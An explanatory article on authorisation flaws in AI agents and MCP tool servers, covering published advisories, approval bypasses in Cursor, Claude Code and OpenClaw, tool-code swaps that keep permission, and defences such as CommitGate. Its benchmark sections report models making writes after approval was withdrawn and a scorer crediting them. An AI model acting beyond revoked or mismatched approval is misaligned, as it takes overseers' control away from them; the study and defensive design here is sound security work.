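| Class | What the server does | Servers |
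|---|---|---|
| No authorisation | Runs the tool without a check | 1,279 |
| Cached authorisation | Checks once, then reuses the stored result | 242 |
| Unreliable run-time authorisation | Checks during calls, but relies on shared memory or partial checks | 1,639 |

The counts add up to more than 2,846 because the classes overlap. The detector rated another 2,554 servers secure, which leaves 737 in neither group, so the flagged share of rated servers is nearer 53%. Popular projects did no better, as only 23 of the 66 rated projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were rated secure.

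The detector makes mistakes in both directions. On a sample of 100 projects, it missed 7.7% of authorisation checks in Python code and 9.9% in JavaScript, and a missed check can make a sound server look faulty. The study also examined published code, not live services. An attack requires a second caller who can reach the server, and there may be none for the programs that run locally on one person's computer.

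The total covers much more than parameter confusion, because it includes servers with no authorisation check. A server that reuses one caller's cached permission for another confuses the two callers, which can happen even if every step concerns the same account.

The count would also miss some cases of parameter confusion, because the method does not compare the record checked with the record changed. The shop's `change_email` compares the username with the session on every call, so the detector could well rate it secure, although it lets Maya edit Omar's account. The 46.4% is therefore neither an estimate of how common parameter confusion is nor an upper limit on it.

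Huang and colleagues don't blame the MCP specification, which leaves developers to decide how far a permission extends. They recommend creating a session when a client connects, tying it to the token and the caller, and checking every later call against it. MCP has retired protocol-level sessions, so servers that follow the July 2026 revision must make this comparison on each request instead. The caller's identity must also come from a verified credential. The study's sample code compares a stored client identifier with a name passed in at connection, which gives no protection if the connecting program can choose that name.

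### Four projects with faults in 2026

Advisories on four open-source projects give enough detail to compare what each project checked with what it acted on. The projects are the Model Context Protocol's Python library, the agent framework agno, the server manager MCPHub, and Grackle, which runs agents in separate workspaces.

| Software | What it checked | What selected the target | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
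| MCP Python library | The caller's access token | A session identifier | Missing check on the session |
| agno | The user in a signed token | A user identifier supplied by the caller | Parameter confusion, in the broader sense used for SAML |
| MCPHub | The user's login | The MCP server chosen in the request | Missing ownership check |
| Grackle | The agent's access to the tool | A task, session or workspace identifier | Missing checks in some tools |

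The Python library's flaw is CVE-2026-52869. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), the library found each session by its identifier without comparing the request's token with the credentials that had opened the session. A client with a valid token of its own could therefore send messages in another client's session and, on the newer of the library's two web connections, read the replies. Session identifiers are random, so an attacker first had to obtain one, perhaps from a log. The flaw affected only servers that authenticated their callers and kept sessions over the web.

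The token established who was calling, but the library never checked whether that caller had a right to the session. It isn't very useful to treat the token as a check on the whole server and the session as a smaller resource inside it, because almost every missing check behind a login would then count as parameter confusion.

Version 1.27.2 of the library records who created each session and responds to anyone else as if the session didn't exist. The same release fixed a related flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-52870* classifies as missing authorisation. Before the fix, any connected client could read or cancel other clients' tasks because the library didn't record which session created them.

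When many people connect through a gateway's one shared client registration, the session repair separates them only if the operator's code also reports the user named in the token. Otherwise, the library separates one gateway from another but not Maya from Omar.

The security company Aikido (2026) reported on 8 May that the agno framework could use a user identifier supplied by the caller instead of the one in the signed token, giving an authenticated caller access to another user's stored memory. As in the SAML attacks, the software verified one identity but could act on another. Version 2.6.5 takes the user from the token before any tool runs.

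Eleven days later, Aikido reported the same mistake in other parts of agno, including the routes for approvals and workflow messages, and version 2.6.6 fixed those. A later change stops the caller from choosing the user ID. Agno's *Extend the AgentOS MCP server with custom, scoped, identity-aware tools* (2026) explains that a tool can declare a `user_id` field, which the software fills from the token. The software leaves this field out of the definition that clients receive, so the model isn't prompted to supply it.

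MCPHub manages many MCP servers for several users. OSV's *CVE-2026-79750* (2026) describes a flaw in how MCPHub controlled access to them. Ordinary users could list and configure only their own servers, but MCPHub didn't enforce ownership when they ran a tool. A user could therefore run tools on a server that was missing from their own list, using the owner's keys. The people who found the flaw used it to read another user's secrets. Version 1.0.30 fixed the flaw.

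OSV's entry is labelled CWE-639, authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key, but the execution route had no ownership check, so no check could have examined the wrong server. In an earlier, cruder MCPHub flaw, the software read a username from the web address and opened a session for that user without authentication, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wf8q-wvv8-p8jf* (2026). A comment in the source code already noted the missing authentication.

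Grackle's agents are supposed to act only within their own tasks and workspaces. GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026) reports that the developers added this check tool by tool and left it out of several tools that change data, though similar tools had it. OffSeq's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw*, a machine-generated summary, lists the tools for updating tasks, deleting tasks and ending sessions among those without the check. The tool server then called the backend with a full-access key, and the backend didn't check the caller, so no later step could catch the omission. GitLab still listed no fix on 12 July 2026.

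Grackle had a similar missing check in March. GitLab's *GHSA-647h-p824-99w7* (2026) describes two search tools that accepted any workspace identifier. An agent from one workspace could read another workspace's data because the code for these tools never received the caller's details to compare with the identifier.

### What a gateway's rules can read

Grackle's history is a good reason to check authorisation in one place. A developer who has to repeat a check in every tool will eventually leave it out of one. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, a team with a gateway can write a rule once, apply it to every agent and tool, and log each decision. The gateway can also record decisions without enforcing them, which helps the team find rules that would block legitimate calls. It blocks calls to a new tool until someone writes a rule that permits them.

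These benefits depend on what the rules can read. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes conditions on:

- the caller's identity, including details in the access token;
- the tool and the gateway;
- the values of the tool's arguments;
- the time;
- scores from filters that look for unsafe content or attacks on the prompt;
- earlier events in the same session.

The list doesn't include the shop's accounts table. According to AWS, rules can't define new kinds of object or refer to kinds from outside the product, so a rule has no direct way to look up the owner of account 4472. AWS also gives an example rule that lets clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients. To apply it, the gateway must get each clinician's list of patients from somewhere, such as the access token. ScopeGate likewise depends on whoever writes its list of permitted accounts.

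Conditions on earlier events partly connect a call to real data. One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only if a balance lookup in the same session returned the destination account within the past hour. If the model invents an account number, or copies one from a stranger's message without looking it up, the gateway refuses the transfer.

The example permits the lookup for any customer. That may be reasonable for transfers, which often go to somebody else. But if the shop copied the pattern to `change_email`, the model could look up Omar's account and then change it. The lookup would prove only that the account exists, so the shop would have to restrict it to accounts Maya owns. AWS also warns that the caller supplies the session identifier. A caller can therefore get around a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session.

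The gateway can get the account's owner through an interceptor, which is the customer's own code for handling each request. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), the gateway runs the interceptor before evaluating the policy, so the interceptor can add information for the rules to use. The shop's interceptor could find that Omar owns account 4472, and a rule could then refuse the call because the token belongs to Maya.

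AWS's rules can read only the inputs that a tool declares, so it seems the tool would have to declare a field for the owner. The model could then fill in that field too, and the interceptor would need to overwrite whatever the model wrote there.

### Getting the caller's identity to the data

A check beside the data, in the accounts service, can read the owner from the row but needs reliable evidence that the request comes from Maya. AWS lists failing to pass on the user's identity as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions. Gurnani describes the effects in an office, where comments appear under a bot's name and people receive data that their own accounts couldn't open.

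The tool server could add a header that names Maya. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* calls this "the textbook confused deputy". Every service behind the agent would have to trust the agent completely, and a compromised agent could name any user.

Forwarding Maya's own token is stronger because the service can verify it. *From Identity Vacuum to Identity Driven Access Control*, by the database company Neo4j, recommends passing the exact token from the login provider to the database. HKU SPACE AI Hub objects that a token is valid only for the service it was issued for, and concludes that forwarding never works when an agent sits in front of a tool gateway.

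That conclusion is too broad. Gurnani gives the example of personal access tokens, which a user obtains for the destination service and the gateway passes on. Internal tools may also accept the same company login as the gateway. The objection is sound for a token issued only for the gateway, since MCP requires a server to reject tokens meant for another service.

In that case, a trusted service can exchange Maya's token for a new one that is issued for the next service and still names her as the user. Gurnani notes that this requires a token service and an agreement about which issuers to trust, so it takes more work to set up. For an overnight job with no user present, he recommends giving the agent its own identity with narrow, fixed permissions.

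Once Maya's identity reaches the accounts service, the service can check whether she owns row 4472 and refuse the write if she doesn't, or it can limit its queries to her own records. It can do this even if the gateway made a mistake or another program bypassed the gateway to reach the tool server.

Some other rules should be enforced at the gateway because the accounts service lacks the information they need. A limit on refunds across several tools depends on calls that the accounts service never receives, and the database may record only that a balance changed, not which tool or agent started the change. The gateway can also refuse unauthenticated requests and pass on the verified caller's identity.

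For `change_email`, the ownership check is safer in the accounts service, beside the data, than in an interceptor. Both can find the owner, but the interceptor does so in a separate lookup. If it finds the owner by username while the tool finds the row by account number, the gateway will approve Maya's account and the tool will change Omar's. The accounts service can check the same row that it is about to write.

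## Approvals that do not cover the action carried out

The accounts service can confirm that Maya owns the row it is about to write, but ownership isn't always enough. Many agents also ask a person to approve an important action before they take it. Suppose the shop's agent asks Maya whether to put maya@new.example on account 4471, and she agrees.

The agent might then send a call that names account 4472, which Maya's approval never covered, however quickly the agent acted. Alternatively, the agent might send exactly the call she approved, but after she has noticed a typing mistake in the address and withdrawn her approval. Her approval covered that change until she withdrew it.

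These failures need different fixes. Rereading the approval just before the write would show that Maya had withdrawn it. It would show that the account was wrong only if the approval recorded an account number and the software compared that number with the one in the call.

### A name that leads to a different file

The classic example of permission going out of date comes from Unix, an operating system where some programs run with administrator rights even when an ordinary user starts them. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes such a program saving data to a file the user has chosen. Because the administrator can write to any file, the program first calls the `access` function to test whether the user could write to this one without special rights. If so, the program opens the file by name.

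Between the two steps, the user can delete the file and make its name point to another, such as the system's password file. The program has then checked the user's own file but writes to the password file. Bishop and Dilger call this a binding flaw, in which a program is written as if a name will keep referring to the same object.

*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) proves that no fixed sequence of steps can make the `access` function safe under two assumptions: no single operation both checks the permission and returns an unchangeable reference to the file, and the attacker can win every race. The attacker puts a permitted file in place before each check and the forbidden file in place before every other step. Every check passes, and every other step finds the same forbidden file, so the program can't detect an inconsistency. The argument also applies to things other than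 files.

Dean and Hu tried to make the attack improbable instead. Their program repeated the check and the opening k more times, confirming each time that it had opened the same file, so an attacker had to win at least 2k + 1 races. Other researchers later broke this defence with a very high success rate. The dependable fix is to make the check and the use atomic, meaning nothing else can happen partway through.

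A short gap between check and use doesn't reliably prevent attacks. In Dean and Hu's tests, the number of successful attacks per million attempts on an unrepeated check was 14 on a single-processor machine and 117,573 on a machine with two processors.

Agents leave much longer gaps, because the model has to generate text between reading a record and acting on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, judged that 56 of 66 tasks from AgentDojo contained a possible race. In the messaging tasks, the gap between two dependent tool calls averaged 1.70 seconds. Combining both calls in one tool shortened it to 0.07 seconds.

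Agents that operate a web browser can also click something other than what they chose. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem widespread in 10 open-source browser agents. On one news site, an advertisement loaded after the agent had looked at the page, so a click meant for the article could land on the advertisement. Checking the page just before clicking cut the gap between looking and clicking from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but couldn't remove it, because browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while an agent decides what to do.

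### Seventeen flaws in approval systems

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) includes 17 published security advisories about agents that acted outside an approval or an operator's policy. The flaws were in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, and the vendors have since fixed them all.

| What the approval covered | What the agent did | Did anything change after approval? | Advisories |
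|---|---|---|---|
| A command | Ran it with different or hidden arguments | No | 4 |
| A command | Ran a different program | No | 2 |
| An action on one machine | Performed it on another machine | No | 2 |
| One folder | Worked in another folder or ran its scripts | No | 2 |
| A request with particular system settings | Ran it with other settings | No | 1 |
| One fixed version of a plugin | Used a different version | No | 1 |
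| A script, program, folder or configuration entry | Used it after its content or location had changed | Yes | 4 |
| An action waiting in a queue | Ran it after the policy had become stricter | Yes | 1 |

Twelve of the 17 flaws did not depend on a race condition. Confirming that the approval was still live wouldn't have stopped those actions, because it was live but covered something else. The cases involving another machine or folder closely resemble the call that changed Omar's account. A command with different arguments may have the right target but the wrong operation. Such a case falls outside the definition of parameter confusion, but the fix is similar.

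Some approvals were too vague to compare with the action. Seven of the repairs changed what the software recorded or what the approver could see, for example by displaying a command's arguments in full. Before such a repair, a person could approve a command without seeing all of it.

The split between 12 and five doesn't show how common each failure is, because 13 of the advisories concern OpenClaw and the selection rules excluded forged approvals, mistakes in parsing commands and actions that had no approval. Vendors assigned CWE-367, MITRE's category for races, to four of the five flaws that involved a change and to none of the other 12, so a developer who searched only that category would miss most of the collection.

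Santos-Grueiro also found a gap between approval and action in two agent frameworks. LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position, while OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval policy or outside records when the tool runs. In tests of LangChain, agents made 28 writes after the relevant facts had changed. A better model could not have prevented these writes, because the model had no turn between the change and the write.

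### What agents do when an approval changes

A benchmark can count an unauthorised change as a success. Santos-Grueiro adapted the tasks of changing an address, returning goods and cancelling an order from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. The study added a revocable permission to change the account and a tool for checking whether that permission was still in force. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

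In one set of runs, the test withdrew the permission just before the first write. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change in all three tasks, and τ-bench's official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit. Qwen rarely completed a task, but it made one unauthorised change, which the scorer also credited. The scorer compares only the retail database with the expected result, and the permission was stored elsewhere, so it could not distinguish these runs from authorised ones. No model made the change after a status query showed it that the permission was gone.

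A larger experiment tested whether agents would notice a change during a task. It used 18 tasks, and the instructions allowed the agent to write only while its approval and the conditions for that approval still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received either no signal, a factual notice, or a status tool it could use at any time. The table shows how many runs, out of 36 unless stated, completed the task through an unauthorised change.

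| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests as possible cybersecurity misuse. Notices nearly eliminated unauthorised changes by GPT, Fable and Sonnet. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it sent the write together with the preparatory call, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT most because GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet.

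The runs without a signal are a harsh test of the models, because in 22 of the 36 the agent's tools couldn't reveal the change. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed it, but GPT made eight unauthorised changes and Sonnet nine. Even a model that always checked could miss a withdrawal that came after its last query, so the service making the write has to run its own check.

Refusing to publish a change doesn't have to end the task. In coding tests with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, when the release service checked only the state of the code, it published all 12 changes whose approval the test had silently withdrawn, but it published none of them when it also checked the approval. After 11 of these 12 refusals, the agent followed its release instructions and published to a staging area, which had its own approval.

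### One complete justification for the exact change

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorisation. The commit point is the last moment at which a system can still withhold a lasting change. At that moment, at least one complete, current justification must cover the exact change. It has up to five parts:

- a live grant, which is a record that a particular action on a particular target is permitted;
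- the facts on which the grant depends, such as the version of a record;
- any earlier steps that must be finished;
- the exact target, operation and content, which must match the request;
- confirmation that the route is still allowed, for example because nobody has cancelled that branch of the work.

Every policy must require the grant and the match with the request. The other parts are optional and depend on the action.

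Suppose an agent has a grant to set the status of support ticket 42, which is at version 7. If the agent's request names ticket 99, the rule requires a refusal, even though the grant is live and neither ticket has changed. The rule also requires a refusal if the request names ticket 42 but the owner has withdrawn the grant. A check on the version alone would allow that request, because ticket 42 is still at version 7.

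The grant and the ticket's version may come from different services, so a developer might check them separately, which can create an approval that nobody gave. Suppose a supervisor gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. The supervisor gives approval 4 for the new version and later withdraws it, but never withdraws approval 3.

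| Justification | Is the approval live? | Does it name the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, given at version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, given at version 8 | No | Yes |

A program that looks for a live approval finds approval 3. If it then looks separately for evidence naming version 8, it finds the evidence supplied with approval 4. Both checks pass, although no live approval covers the ticket as it now stands.

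The separate checks establish that each condition is met by some justification, but the rule requires a single justification that meets every condition. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation of the rule, enforces this by having each service sign its evidence together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, so that the program can reject a mixture of evidence from different justifications.

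Mixed evidence appears only in cases constructed for the study, not in the 17 advisories, so nobody knows how often it causes trouble in practice. The rule also allows more than one valid approval, so if two supervisors approve the same change and one withdraws, the other's approval is still sufficient.

### How CommitGate works

CommitGate runs between the agent and the service that makes the change. The agent can pass along the identifiers of possible justifications, but it can't supply or alter the evidence. A trusted adapter, written for each system, collects the evidence from the services responsible for it. CommitGate then follows these steps:

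1. It takes the exact change requested and the list of possible justifications.
2. It goes through the list in order. If a justification lacks a required part, CommitGate notes that evidence is missing and moves to the next.
3. It looks up the current state and tests the whole justification, including who signed each part, whether the parts belong together and whether they match the request.
4. When a justification passes, CommitGate sends the request to the service that will make the change.
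5. That service checks the authority again and makes the change in one atomic step.
6. If no justification passes, CommitGate refuses the request and reports whether evidence was missing or had failed a test.

The check in step 5 is essential because someone could withdraw an approval after step 3. Santos-Grueiro compared four arrangements on three small services, sending each arrangement 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised requests.

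| Arrangement | Authorised changes made | Unauthorised changes made |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12 | 12 |
| Recheck of the record, separate from the write | 12 | 9 |
| Full check inside the write | 12 | 0 |
| CommitGate and a full check inside the write | 12 | 0 |

The full check inside the write was therefore just as safe without CommitGate. CommitGate did refuse some requests earlier, give better explanations for refusals and let several services share the same code.

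A shop that keeps the relevant facts in one row can make this check with an ordinary database command:

```sql
UPDATE accounts
SET email = 'maya@new.example'
WHERE account_id = 4471
  AND owner = 'maya'
  AND frozen = false;
```

The database tests the conditions and writes the row as a single operation. If a fraud investigator has already frozen the account, no row matches and nothing changes. The same happens if the command contains 4472, because the owner's name in the command comes from Maya's session and Omar owns that account.

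This is harder when the approvals and the accounts are in separate services, because one database transaction can't normally cover both. In that case, CommitGate uses a reservation, a single-use permission that covers one exact change and expires after a set time. The approval service checks the original approval and issues the reservation, and the service that owns the record uses up the reservation in the same step as the write.

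In tests with separate services, the reservation system refused every request whose approval had ended before the approval service issued a reservation. Rechecking both services just before the write let through requests whose approval ended immediately after the recheck. But a reservation can remain valid after its approval ends. One due to expire at tick 12 of a simulated clock still worked after the owner withdrew the approval at tick 11.

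On average, CommitGate's check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program that enforced the same policy, in a complete process lasting 47 to 57 milliseconds. This difference understates the time that protection adds, because the simpler program also used reservations. In one desktop run, issuing a reservation took a median of about 30 milliseconds, a step that an unprotected write would skip. Even this is short compared with the seconds that a model may take to choose its next action.

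Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that every change made under the rule has a valid justification, given these assumptions:

- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- Every protected write goes through the service that makes the final check.
- The final check and the write are atomic.
- The services that supply evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier.

The proof covers a mathematical model of the system, not the Python programs used in the experiments. A shop could easily break the second assumption, for example with a forgotten maintenance script that writes directly to the accounts table.

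### When a tool's code changes but its permission remains

Users often give an agent lasting permission to use a tool by name. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that in all seven agent frameworks they tested, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, this permission could persist after the tool's code had changed. The tool's name is like the Unix file name, because after an update it refers to code that nobody has examined. Asking the user to confirm each call doesn't solve the problem, because the user approves the call and not the code it runs.

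To measure the risk, the researchers updated their own harmless tools to also perform an unauthorised action on test data. The action succeeded in 97.6% of tasks, and the agents completed the legitimate task 95.9% of the time, so a user would usually have seen no obvious sign of a problem.

Kan and colleagues conclude that permission should apply to the exact code that someone examined and should lapse when the code changes. A hash of the code, like those used to check SAML assertions, can reveal the change. But every legitimate update then needs a new review. The researchers tried accepting updates that closely resembled the approved file, but a threshold strict enough to reject their three harmful updates also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate ones. A matching hash also does not prove that the code is safe, so limits on what the tool can do are still necessary.

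### The cost of checking again

A recheck can refuse work that is still safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares several checks on a PostgreSQL database. In one of its examples, an agent is about to publish a validated data snapshot when another program updates an audit field. The update changes the snapshot's version number, but the snapshot is still fit to publish.

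In 1,600 trials with harmless changes like this, a check that blocked the write after any change in the system stopped every action. A check on the record's version stopped 80%, and a check on the conditions that made the action safe stopped none. The median delay was 0.19 milliseconds for the conditions check and 0.10 milliseconds for the version check. None of the three checks allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had listed in advance.

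The version check worked only when the software kept its own record of the version the model had seen. When the check relied on the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models wrote a different number that happened to match the changed record. The models in that comparison were small, and those that copied the number correctly rarely caused the problem. Even so, the model does not need to supply the number, because the software can record it.

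Version checks are especially disruptive when several agents work on one record. When 16 workers tried to change the same ticket at once, Santos-Grueiro found that only one attempt in 16 succeeded, because the first write changed the version on which the other approvals depended. In another test, all five models grouped two writes approved at the same version. The first write invalidated the approval for the second, so the protected service refused the second write. A person who had approved both together might reasonably see that refusal as a mistake.

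Agents don't always recover from a refusal. In 42 of each model's runs in the protected version of the 18-task study, the agent had a permitted way to continue after the change. GPT found it in 30 of those runs, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine.

A system that requires current evidence also depends on the services that provide it. If the approval service is unavailable, the system has to refuse new changes, even those that a person has approved. Longer reservations can allow work to continue through short delays, but they also prolong the agent's authority after a withdrawal. In tests on cloud machines with 16 workers changing separate records, about 96% of writes succeeded with 100-millisecond reservations, and all succeeded with one-second reservations. Santos-Grueiro did not test outages of the approval service. A shop can probably delay a change of email address without much harm, but delaying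 an urgent payment could be more serious.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) points out that an agent's own last-minute check doesn't make a write atomic when it goes to an outside service the operator doesn't control, and that the service must support a conditional update or a transaction. Without that support, there is always a moment when the request has been sent but has not yet taken effect. *Matoi* (2026) describes this limit in its trial with GitHub, where withdrawing permission locally can't recall a request already sent.

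The hardest problem is deciding what to check. The condition check in Zheng and colleagues' study let through all five additional hazards that its conditions didn't cover. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) reports the same weakness in a system that ties a single-use permission to an action and the facts that justified it. In Shu's own test, the system carried out none of the 4,403 invalid actions and all 5,899 valid ones. In a broader set of 2,560 attacks written by other researchers, it carried out 25% of the invalid actions, mainly because its policy omitted relevant facts, such as where information came from.

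Shu also tested a program labelled "CommitGuard-faithful", which carried out 44.5% of the invalid actions in the broader set. Santos-Grueiro treats this program as a third-party reimplementation of the commit-time design and objects that it used a different policy and final check. The result is therefore weak evidence about CommitGate, but it shows how much the outcome depends on the policy.

The shop's database command checks who owns the account and whether the account is frozen, but not whether Maya approved the new address, so it would save a stranger's address that the agent had taken from the kettle review.

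## Giving the check and the tool a single reference

The failing call went wrong because the check and the write each had an identifier of its own. Comparing the two would catch the mismatch, but a developer can also write the function so that there is nothing left to compare. The shop has three ways of doing this, all starting from the same faulty code:

```
def change_email(session, username, account_id, new_email):
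    require(username == session.user)         # checks Maya
    account = accounts.find(id=account_id)    # may find Omar
    account.set_email(new_email)
```

### Take the account from the session

The shop can store Maya's account number in her session when she logs in, and drop both identifiers from the call:

```
def change_email(session, new_email):
    account = accounts.find(id=session.account_id)
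    account.set_email(new_email)
```

The model now writes only the new address. Even if it has Omar's number, the function has no argument for it. If the tool server is a separate program, it can take the account from Maya's verified access token instead. The function must also ignore any undeclared `account_id` in the call, because many MCP servers accept fields that their tools don't declare.

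This works when a session has only one possible target. If Maya also owns account 4473, the application has to set the session's account from the page she has open. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed MCP's protocol-level sessions, describes the same limit. In one example, several agents researching products for a single order need a shared shopping basket but separate browsers, and no way of dividing the work into sessions allows both. Giving each basket and browser its own identifier solves the problem, but then the model is choosing targets again.

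### Resolve the name once

If the call has to name its target, the code should search for the account once and use the record it finds for everything that follows. Here `name` is whatever the model supplied:

```
# before
require(may_edit(session.user, find_ignoring_case(name)))
find_exact(name).set_email(new_email)

# after
account = find_exact(name)
require(may_edit(session.user, account))
account.set_email(new_email)
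```

If two customers were called "maya" and "Maya", the old code could check one account and edit the other. In the new code, the record checked, c(q), is always the record edited, e(q), however the search interprets the name. GitLab and Django used the same idea when they began sending password reset links to the address in the record they had found.

The benefit disappears if `set_email` takes a name and searches again, or if the save copies a key from the request, as Cerebrate's did. A gateway that runs the check also can't pass the record in its memory to a separate tool server. The server receives only text and has to look up the account again, unless the gateway sends a signed permission for the account it checked.

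The developer still has to write the right rule and remember to apply it. If someone deletes the `require` line, the function still works for every honest customer, so the deletion may go unnoticed.

### Search only the caller's records

The lookup can also do the work of the check:

```
# before
require(username == session.user)
account = accounts.find(id=account_id)
account.set_email(new_email)

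# after
account = accounts.find(id=account_id, owner=session.user)
if account is None:
    refuse("No such account")
account.set_email(new_email)
```

If the model sends 4472 on Maya's behalf, the search finds nothing, so the function has no record to edit. Maya can still choose between 4471 and 4473. She gets the same reply for Omar's account as for a number that doesn't exist, so she can't use the tool to find out which numbers are in use.

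A developer can forget the `owner` condition as easily as a separate check. The shop can reduce that risk by letting customer-facing tools reach the accounts table only through a function that adds the condition. If a batch request lists ten accounts and the search finds nine, the tool should refuse the request or report the missing account rather than silently updating the nine.

The table compares the three forms, assuming the lookup, any check and the write all run in one program that has the caller's verified identity.

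| How things can go wrong | Account from the session | Record resolved once | Search of the caller's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fields name different accounts | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Two parsers or searches read one value differently | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| The model names another customer's account | Stops it | Stops it if the rule is right | Stops it |
| The model names the caller's other account | Stops it if the session holds one account | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
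| The write copies an extra field, such as a new owner | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| The record changes between the lookup and the write | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

The code above avoids the extra-field problem only because `set_email` changes one field.

### Hardy's compiler

With any of these repairs, the tool server's database login can still edit every customer's row, so each function has to restrict that access itself. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a program in the same position. The story, which Hardy called nearly true, took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

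Tymshare's customers could run a compiler from a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, which it saved in a file called (SYSX)STAT. So that it could write to this file, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

The billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

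Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them:

- The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there.
- It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code, and somebody with proper access to the directory might want output there.
- It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the compiler might need a change whenever someone added another.

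The code for debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. To foresee the error, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Tymshare added a system call to "switch hats" that let the compiler specify whether it was using the customer's authority or its own. A request to open (SYSX)BILL under the customer's authority then failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

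The operating system checked and opened the same file, so the compiler's mistake wasn't parameter confusion. The system tested the compiler's right to that file when it should have tested the customer's. The shop's fault has a similar origin, though, because the request supplied only the target's name and the permission to act on it came from somewhere else.

### The capability argument

Hardy's solution was to replace such names with capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. A capability both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would have its own capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), explain why this should prevent the attack. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

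1. Every request to use a resource must identify it in some way.
2. In a capability system, the only way to identify a resource is to present a capability for it.
3. Nobody can forge a capability. A program must create the resource or receive the capability from someone who has it.
4. A caller who can identify a resource to another program therefore already has authority over it, and hands over that authority with the request.
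5. If the receiving program acts through the capability it was handed, it uses the caller's authority and not its own.

Tymshare's customer had no right to the billing file, so he would have had no capability for it to hand over. In the shop, Maya's agent would pass a capability for account 4471. That one reference would both identify the account and authorise the change, so the tool could not check permission for one account and change another.

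A program that works this way doesn't need to know what its callers are allowed to do. Alan Karp, replying to Miller (2026) in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, points out that in many situations knowing this would violate a policy or even the law, and gives the US health privacy act as an example. The shop doesn't have this problem, because it already stores the owner of each account.

The opposite of this arrangement is ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a door with no key that opens by itself for anyone with permission. When a Unix program opens a file, it passes the file's name without credentials, and the request succeeds or fails. The shop's tool server likewise names row 4472, and the database allows the write because the login covers every row.

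Making programs select an authority helps, but it isn't sufficient. A program can try each authority it holds until one works, and then whoever named the target has in effect chosen the authority. Tymshare's "switch hats" call and the shop's `owner` condition both let a program select whose authority to use, but the target is still passed as a name. They work only if the programmer selects correctly every time.

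Tyler Close argues in *ACLs don't* that access lists, which record who may use each resource, can't make correct decisions when more than two parties interact, because information is lost as messages pass between them. That accurately describes a database that receives only the tool server's login. Forwarding Maya's verified identity restores much of the missing information, so the claim seems too strong for the shop. But `change_email` might also add a line to an audit log that Maya must not be able to edit. The tool server would then need her authority for the account and its own for the log, like the compiler with its two files.

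### Using the wrong reference

Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked other capability designers for a proof that capability systems rule out confused deputies, and William Leslie answered with a counterexample. A program can keep its capabilities in a map, a table that finds each one by a key, and let the client choose the key. The shop's tool server could easily do this by storing a capability for every customer's account under the account number. If the model sent 4472, the tool server would fetch Omar's capability and use it. The number is then a bare name again, which breaks the second step of the argument.

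Mark Miller, replying to Karp, accepted that the argument holds only for programs that use capabilities for every target. He called this a severe restriction that many normal programs don't meet, though he expected most of those to be safe anyway.

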